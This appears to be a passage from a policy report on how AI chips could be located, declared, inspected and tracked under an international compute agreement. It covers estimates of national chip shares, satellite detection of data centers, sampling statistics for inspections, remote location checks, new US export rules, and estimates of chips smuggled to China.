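Trade records give a better idea of where chips are than ownership figures do. Using customs data and figures on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% or so in other countries. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, since the 72% covers chips in the United States, whoever owns them, while the 71% covers chips owned by five American companies, wherever the chips are.

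Customs data mostly record the value of servers rather than the chips inside them, and the importing and exporting countries' records may not match. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this difference consistent with smuggling.

Estimates of China's share vary by a factor of three, mainly because they answer different questions.

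| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership data | Chips sold to Chinese companies, without smuggled chips, end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, customs data | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, plus chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | about 14% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers in China, March 2025 | 15% |

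The last row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 large systems found through public sources. Those systems make up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so the national shares in this row are the least reliable of the four.

ChinaTalk's estimate is the most detailed. It puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these are legal imports, 450,000 are smuggled and 900,000 are Chinese-made. The largest and least certain part, about 1 million, is chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI companies would need and arrived at nearly the same total. That agreement is encouraging, but both estimates have wide ranges, and ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if the figure were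 accurate far beyond the nearest order of magnitude.

A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). This equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker meant 16-bit operations, a little below ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 800,000 if he meant 8-bit operations. A declaration that left out the number format would be ambiguous in the same way.

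The rented chips raise the question of who should declare them. ChinaTalk names a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves both ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. Under a rule based on territory, Malaysia would have to declare the cluster, although neither its owner nor its user is Malaysian. If Malaysia, China and the United States each left the declaration to the others, the chips would appear on no list, even though no country had made a false declaration.

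### What satellites and permits show

Researchers can find many large data centers without the owners' help. Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and building permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, around the building or on its roof. They also have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse might have one of these features but is unlikely to have all of them.

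The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the number of chips. Analysts count the units and their fans, work out how much heat they can remove, and from this calculate the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The first step works fairly well. For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. Analysts estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin before they realised that they had mistaken one kind of cooling unit for another.

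Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test because Huawei discloses little about it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, tracks the site building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025, streaks of colour on images of the cooling fans indicated that the fans were turning, so the first building was probably running. Another building had its cooling towers by March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was rising. Epoch AI didn't count it as running until May, when the fans were moving and cars were parked outside. A third building followed in August. By then Epoch AI put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

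The images show buildings and cooling, from which the chips have to be inferred. Epoch AI assumes that the site holds Huawei's 910B and 910C, and that about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. By its formula, if all the chips were 910Cs, 170 megawatts would support about 106,000 of them at that occupancy, or 82,000 H100-equivalents. If all were 910Bs, it would support about 186,000 chips but only 66,000 H100-equivalents. With better chips, the same buildings could hold far more computing capacity and would look no different from above. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2, 170 megawatts would support 200,000 H100-equivalents.

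These methods now cover a large part of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues' list reached 10% to 20% in March 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its newer list covered 44% in September 2026, with 86 sites. By 3 December the list covered 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest sites, all in the United States, hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's stock.

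Finding the other half would be slower. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and acknowledges that it is missing many sites below 100 megawatts. One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Outside the United States, permits are often not available online. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little.

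A small research group found the 46% using commercial satellite images and public documents. Governments have sharper satellites and can demand electricity records and customer lists at home, so they could find more, and the 46% is closer to a minimum than a maximum. The group's results also show that the United States would be far easier to survey than China.

### Who holds the rest

Owners other than the hyperscalers, Chinese buyers and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) held between a sixth and a fifth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents. This group is roughly Epoch AI's "Other" category plus a few large cloud companies that Epoch tracks by name. "Other" is whatever is left after subtracting the known owners' holdings from the total, so errors in those owners' figures also make "Other" wrong. The duplicate Oracle chips added only 5% to the world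 total but made this group look at least a quarter larger than it was.

Smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, probably hold much of the stock that the hyperscalers don't. They publish less than the hyperscalers do, and ChinaTalk considers their Chinese customers the least understood part of China's supply. Companies outside the cloud business also buy AI chips. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and Tesla has its own fleet. Most of these owners are not AI developers and might not expect an arms agreement to apply to them.

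Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their list rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The public share of all chips is probably even lower, since governments and universities tend to announce their supercomputers and companies often don't. Some public supercomputers are still large. El Capitan, at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips. Its location is public, but few governments would let foreign inspectors into a weapons laboratory to count chips.

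Small holders would take the most work to inspect and account for the least capacity. If only a tenth of the remainder, say 400,000 H100-equivalents, were held in groups of 64, inspectors would have to inspect more than 6,000 separate rooms in offices, hospitals and university basements. Each group would be well above the draft treaty's limit of sixteen. Satellites would not detect these rooms, because each would use only about as much electricity as a few dozen homes.

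## Checking the chips a state declares

To check that a building holds the chips its owner says it holds, inspectors need a detailed list of the chips and permission to go inside. Revenue figures and satellite images cannot show this. If a state provides the list and access, inspectors can check its declaration much as auditors check the stock in a warehouse.

### The declaration and the register

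Serial numbers are the most important thing that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues asks a state to list about its chips. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips at each of two sites but has secretly moved half of them elsewhere. It could truck the remaining 10,000 from one declared site to the other between visits, and both counts would match. Inspectors who had recorded serial numbers at the first site would recognise the chips at the second. Inspectors could attach their own tag to any chip without a readable number.

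The declarations would go into a running register with one row for each chip. Each row would need to give the chip's model, serial number, building, rack and slot, so that an inspector can pick any row and find the chip.

An agreement must also specify which chips states have to declare. Scher and Thiergart expect it to name certain models as AI chips and exclude the rest, as American export controls do. The agreement could also exclude small sites, but they warn that developers may learn to train one model across many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so even fairly small data centers may need monitoring. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would leave small sites out. The size cutoff greatly affects the workload, because a register of large sites might cover a few hundred buildings, while the draft treaty's limit of sixteen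 H100-equivalents would add thousands of small rooms.

A state may not want to give a rival a complete map of its data centers. It could instead file a hash of each row of its declaration, which is a short string of characters calculated from the text. Any change to the text produces a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the text. The state would first add a random number to each row so that outsiders could not guess the contents by trial and error. It would then reveal any row the inspectors picked, and they could confirm that the row matched the hash filed months earlier. But hashes hide duplicates, so a state could enter one chip in two rows and move it to whichever slot the inspectors asked to see.

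### How many chips to check

At five minutes a chip, a team of ten inspectors working eight hours a day would need more than three months to check every chip at a site with 100,000 declared chips. They can learn nearly as much from a random sample.

Let d be the share of listed chips that are missing. If an inspector picks a row at random, the chip is in its place with probability 1 − d. The probability that n such checks all find the chip in place is (1 − d)ⁿ, so

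probability of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5% of the declared chips are missing, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If 1% are missing, they need 299 checks for the same chance. The table gives the number of checks for other cases.

| Share of declared chips missing | Missing at a site of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
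|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The size of the site barely affects the number of checks needed, because the formula contains only the share of chips that is missing. The formula is approximate because inspectors don't check the same chip twice, so each chip they find in place makes the next one slightly more likely to be missing. At a site of 1,000 chips with 5% missing, they would need 57 checks instead of 59. The number falls much lower only at very small sites, reaching 45 at a site of 100 chips with the same share missing.

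At a large site, though, a small share can still be a lot of chips. One percent of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's training limit in about twelve days. To have a 95% chance of noticing that sixteen chips were missing from a site that size, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 of its chips.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole country. A random sample of 299 chips from a national register of a million would probably reveal a shortfall of 10,000, however the state had spread the missing chips among its sites. But inspectors would have to travel to every site where a sampled chip was listed. If they instead checked every chip at 10 of 100 sites, a state that had taken all the missing chips from a single site would have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

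### When the formula fails

The formula holds only if the owner can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose. The state has to file its list before the inspectors draw the sample, and the inspectors have to reach each chosen chip before anyone can fill an empty slot. At a large site, that requires watching the doors and storerooms during the check.

Inspectors must also be able to recognise a false entry, because an owner could substitute a weaker or broken chip for a good one. If inspectors notice only half of these substitutions, a 5% shortfall looks like 2.5%, and they need 119 checks instead of 59. Reading the serial number from the server's software is quick, but the owner controls the software. A better test is to run a short calculation on the chip and time it. This would easily detect an H20 substituted for an H100, because the H20 is much slower.

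Honest states' lists also contain mistakes, because technicians replace failed chips and a register updated every 90 days lags behind. If 1% of the rows are wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 59 will include at least one wrong row in about 45% of inspections, and a sample of 299 will do so in about 95%. If the agreement treated every mismatch as a violation, inspectors using the larger sample would almost always accuse an honest state. Inspectors would need to follow up each mismatch by asking for the repair record and the broken chip, and the agreement would have to set a limit on unexplained mismatches.

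A more basic limit is that inspectors choose chips to check from the state's declaration, so they can never choose one the state left out. If a state owns 100,000 chips and declares 90,000, inspectors could check a sample of 299 declared chips, find them all in place, and conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the 90,000 are missing. They would get the same result whether the state owned 90,000 chips or a million.

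Auditors reduce this problem by also picking items from the warehouse floor and looking for them on the list. Inspectors could do the same with chips. If 5% of the chips at a declared site were unlisted, a random sample of 59 from its racks and storerooms would have a 95% chance of including at least one unlisted chip. This works only in buildings inspectors can enter, so it would miss chips in a warehouse the state never declared.

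### Seals, cameras and later visits

After the baseline inspection, inspectors have to keep the count accurate. The cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose would help with that.

Seals could also save work. A seal is a tag or enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it, so an inspector who has counted and sealed a crate of spare chips only needs to check the seal next time. Running servers are harder to seal because technicians have to open them. The training run for Meta's Llama models on 16,000 GPUs had roughly 330 unexpected interruptions from confirmed or suspected hardware problems in 54 days. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 38 hardware failures a day. Not all would require opening a server, but inspectors would still spend much of their time replacing seals. Watching the building's exits would be easier than sealing thousands of machines inside it.

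Later visits can use smaller samples. If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 20 chips has a 64% chance of revealing it, and three visits with a new sample of 20 each have a combined 95% chance, as long as the owner does not put the chips back. Visits on known dates give the owner time to do that. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, criticises an American bill for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, which nuclear inspectors treat as essential.

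An owner can also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal hides a violation, and suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. Otherwise, a state that had emptied a site would do better to refuse inspectors than to admit them.

The people who work at a site are another source of evidence. Removing 1,000 chips from a guarded building would involve technicians, drivers and managers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the few methods that need little preparation, but say it is unclear how well either works. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are, and an interview depends on whether the person questioned can lie convincingly.

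The two reports differ on how much verification depends on such visits. Scher and Thiergart start by locating the chips, and argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which should give meaningful evidence of compliance without the others. These are security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence agencies. None of the six involves inspectors counting chips. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with what the chips compute, and a count is only a starting point for checking that. Scher and Thiergart's approach of locating the chips first is better suited to a fixed stock of chips that nobody has yet located.

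### Checking a chip from a distance

Visits are slow and intrusive, so several researchers want chips to identify and locate themselves over the internet. The identity check, usually called remote attestation, has four steps:

1. The maker stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. A verifier sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip combines the random number with its private key to produce a signature, and sends the signature back.
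4. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that only that private key could have produced the signature.

Because the random number is new each time, an owner can't replay an old answer. A valid signature therefore shows that something holding a working key is online at that moment.

The same exchange can give a rough location, because no signal travels faster than light. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). The reply has to come back as well, so

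maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a verifier's computer in Singapore receives an answer two milliseconds after querying a chip, a chip connected by fibre is at most 200 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious verifier would allow 300 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer by fibre, so it could not pass as a chip in Malaysia. Its owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer.

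This is precise enough for export controls, where officials mostly want to know which country a chip is in. Scher and Thiergart see the imprecision as an advantage, since a state could prove roughly where its chips are without revealing the exact site. But an inspector checking a register needs to know which building a chip is in. If a chip had been moved to a warehouse ten kilometres from its declared data center, its reply would arrive about a tenth of a millisecond earlier or later, and ordinary network traffic causes larger variations.

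Remote checks also have requirements that many chips already sold may not meet. Each chip needs its own private key, stored where the owner cannot read it, and software that responds to the verifier. The chip must be switched on and connected to the internet, and the verifier needs trusted computers near enough to measure a short delay. Spare chips in storage, chips in military networks with no outside connection, and broken chips would all fail to respond, and verifiers could not tell these cases apart without a visit.

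The private key is the weakest point, because someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the verifier and run the chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect location checks to need new chips or a second processor beside existing ones, and probably better tamper protection either way. Baker and colleagues write that some security features of this kind are already common, but that insecure chips might have to be replaced. They also list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem, since China would have to trust Nvidia's list of public keys and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

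Adding a separate processor to a server avoids replacing the AI chips, but the processor reports its own location, not theirs. An inspector would therefore have to seal it to the server so that the owner could not move one without the other. The processor could reduce the number of later visits but not replace the first one. Nvidia's recent chips, including its expected output for 2026, total roughly 13 million, so one processor for every eight chips would require about 1.6 million processors. They would be simple enough for older fabs to make during a halt.

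### Why a halt would keep better chips from arriving

Many proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or next to a chip that report what it does or limit what it can do. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers would still have to develop openly published designs for tamper-proofing and secure start-up, find a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and then persuade the makers of leading AI chips to adopt the designs.

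While production grows quickly, such features would spread through the stock within a few years. If the world's computing capacity kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year and every new chip had a secure location feature, chips with the feature would make up about 62% of capacity after one year (1 − 1/2.6) and about 85% after two. This assumes that every maker, including Huawei, adopted the feature at once, so the real shares would be lower.

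After a halt, the share of chips with the feature would stay where it was on the last day of production. If no chip had the feature by then, none ever would, unless an agreement allowed fabs to make replacements. Chips that verifiers had hoped to replace with better ones would remain in use until they failed.

Additions to existing hardware would then be the only technical route. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a device called FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. It would pair each AI chip with a secure processor that could, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. Baker and colleagues agree that some such devices could be added to existing chips, but think the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

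Some FlexHEG designs would enclose the chip so that any tampering destroyed it. Owners would find this much harder to accept after a halt, because they could no longer spend $30,000 to replace a chip destroyed by a false alarm.

### What existed in December 2026

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that checks the location of some of its chips. In a press release dated 30 November 2026, Nvidia said customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is around 1% of Nvidia's recent chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool judges location from communication delays and from data that the servers report about themselves.

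Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller AI cloud companies) based outside the United States to use the tool. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that ignores it. Nvidia made the announcement while American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips.

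Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks chips' locations without new hardware, but it is meant to catch smugglers and dishonest resellers. Scher and Thiergart think location checks need new hardware because they want a check that still works when a government with skilled engineers tries to defeat it. Fleet Intelligence helps American officials find American chips abroad, but the announcement describes no way for a Chinese inspector to confirm that a chip is in Texas.

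The Commerce Department has begun to collect more information about chips abroad. In a press release dated 15 November, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around those controls (BIS, 2026). The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on publication on 19 November, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

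Under the rule, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The same limit applies to companies based in Macau or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Total processing performance is the draft treaty's second measure of speed. An H100 scores 15,824 on it, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At the draft treaty's rate, that many chips would take about sixteen days to perform 10²⁴ operations. The rule treats data centers that work together as a single data center, so an operator cannot escape it by splitting its chips among buildings. An agreement with a size limit for declared sites would need a similar provision.

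The rule is useful for counting chips because of the paperwork it requires. Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that exporters now need licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Users with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt, but exporters must file monthly reports on the chips they send to those users.

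The rule also covers some chips already installed in foreign data centers. These can require new authorization if the owner starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must find out who a data center's customers are and who controls those customers. Under Holland & Knight's interpretation in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an exporter is presumed to know about the forbidden use if the data center can't or won't provide enough information.

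These records could help settle who should declare rented chips, such as those that Chinese companies use in Malaysia. But they would go to the US government, and they would show little about chips sold before November 2026 to data centers without Chinese customers. Malaysia may fill part of that gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

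Congress was considering a wider requirement. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would target smuggling. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared all three for the final defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

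The Chip Security Act would make chips easier to locate. Rehman quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be hardware, software or a periodic audit at the customer's site. It would have to use techniques feasible on the day the act became law, so chipmakers would not have to design new chips.

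The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Fleet Intelligence announcement a few weeks later makes his account more believable, at least for tracking chips whose owners cooperate.

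The March text would leave out most of the world's chips. It covers only chips in foreign countries, and about 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. It would also leave out foreign chips that stay in the same country with the same owner, because the requirement applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. After a halt, the act would have no new chips to cover, but its effect on old ones would grow, because most buyers could get chips only through resale and the act would cover resales abroad.

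### A register with no new deliveries

A halt would make the register much easier to maintain. Without one, each new chip would need a new row, and by Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Nvidia makes about 16,000 chips a day. With capacity growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, a register that was complete on one day would cover only about 79% of the world's capacity 90 days later, when the draft treaty's next update was due. An inspector who found unlisted chips at a site would have to consider that they might have arrived since the last update.

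After a halt, once the last unfinished chips had left the packaging plants, a chip arriving at one site would have to come from another site rather than from new production, so every arrival in the register should have a matching departure. If a data center in Malaysia reported 500 chips from a seller in Singapore, inspectors could check that the same 500 serial numbers had left the seller's list. A chip whose number appeared nowhere in the register would be evidence that someone had kept undeclared chips, and its maker's sales records might show who had bought it.

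China would be an exception if its fabs kept running. Huawei could keep making about 2,700 chips a day using Chinese-made memory, so an unlisted Ascend chip could be either newly made or previously hidden. Inspectors would need serial numbers from the packaging plants to tell which.

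## Smuggled, resold and stockpiled chips

Inspectors can search declared sites for unlisted chips, but most uncounted chips would be elsewhere, and outsiders can only estimate how many there are. The published estimates cover chips smuggled into China, because American export controls gave prosecutors, journalists and researchers a reason to look for them.

### Four ways a chip can go uncounted

Smugglers bring chips into a country in violation of another country's export rules. Owners also resell chips, often legally, after which the maker's records list the wrong holder. A company or government could buy chips openly before a crisis, store them and leave them off its declaration. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may hold chips that their governments would refuse to declare. These categories overlap, since smugglers usually sell their chips and a military laboratory can buy from a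 reseller.

Nearly all smuggled, resold and stockpiled chips are already counted in the world total. Nvidia records a sale whether a chip ends up in Malaysia or in Shenzhen, so smuggling changes where chips are but not the total. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figure for China, so its database presumably still lists them under their first buyers, many in the category "Other". The danger for an agreement is therefore that one country could have far more chips than its rivals think, even if the world estimate is accurate.

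### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time but roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. At the top of the range, most of China's capacity would have been smuggled in. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

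The median number of actual chips is lower, at 466,000, because many of the smuggled chips were the faster Blackwells. Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026) reported the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million as a number of GPUs, which overstates the count by a third to a half.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China from both ends, by looking at chips leaving lawful supply chains and at chips reaching users in China. For the export side, it added up the public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90% of that capacity, and the other ten cases total less than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

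The list could overstate smuggling, because courts have tested few of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that reports are about 80% accurate and lowers the figures further for individual cases. The list also misses undiscovered schemes, so Epoch AI divides the total by 25%, its estimate of the share of smuggling that becomes public. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

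The other method starts in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that go through sellers

Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each sold between 204 and 12,000 smuggled chips in 2024. It also assumes that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, because some companies arrange their own imports. Middle values of roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after dividing by 82% to include those direct imports. For April to July 2025, when Washington had banned the H20 and demand for smuggled chips rose, Epoch AI allows for sellers handling up to 40,000 chips a year. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range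 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why the range is so wide

The export-side estimate depends mostly on the detection rate. A median of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents and a detection rate of 25% imply that the known cases come to about 130,000 after the reductions. The same cases would imply about 165,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%, a span close to the whole published range.

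Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion, where investigators detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for chip smuggling, but one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Epoch AI expects the rate to be higher than for some other illegal trades because a smuggler caught once often leaves records of earlier shipments.

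The doubtful number in the resale estimate is sales per seller, which varies almost sixtyfold between the low and high assumptions. Journalists have only a rough idea of it. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Several sellers may also offer the same chips, or chips they don't have.

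Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the export-side estimate. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one method is often offset by a low result from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods' errors are mostly unrelated, but both methods use some of the same news stories. Epoch AI also could not tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China were those in the Supermicro indictment.

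### Other estimates and how independent they are

Before most of the large smuggling cases were public, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that about 4% of the world's AI chip output might reach China illegally in 2025 in the best case for smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is also about 4% of the capacity added worldwide that year, if the total grew 2.6 times to 20 million, an increase of around 12 million. The comparison is rough because CNAS counted chips, not capacity, but the share it treated as an extreme case now looks close to the median estimate.

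CNAS's later report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, extrapolated from known cases. ChinaTalk took that figure, treated every chip as an H100, and added 312,000 from its own simulation of 2025, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares the estimates in H100-equivalents. The CNAS figure is below 140,000 there because Epoch AI assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s when converting it.

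| Source | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

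The estimates overlap considerably, but they all depend partly on CNAS data. ChinaTalk built its total on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its 2024 numbers of sellers and sales per seller from CNAS. A mistake by CNAS about the Chinese market would therefore affect all of them.

Estimates of smuggled chips also change quickly when a new case appears. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment to 312,000 after it. Since two cases account for almost 90% of the known capacity, one undiscovered scheme of similar size could add more than hundreds of small ones.

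CNAS found more direct evidence by searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, and the stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang was a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Supermicro is not a defendant.

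Prosecutors allege a conspiracy to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI converts this to roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, but notes that prosecutors explicitly allege arrival in China for only $510 million worth of servers. Because they also allege elsewhere in the indictment that most of the servers went on to China, Epoch AI's simulation uses values between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

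Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea makes it much harder to doubt that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or whether the other two defendants are guilty.

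In the same case, a Commerce Department officer went in December 2025 to inspect servers that a buyer claimed to have in storage. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China and the officer was looking at dummies. The officer would have found out at once by switching on a few machines and timing a calculation.

A paperwork check might have raised suspicion earlier, because prosecutors allege that the buyer, a front company, had no room to store or use what it was ordering. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that Nvidia executives told a think tank researcher in 2025 that they checked whether customers had enough power to run their chips. But the front company bought from Supermicro, and a check by the chip's maker does little if the server maker doesn't repeat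 it.

### The Megaspeed case

The Singapore company Megaspeed bought its Nvidia chips for cloud data centers in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

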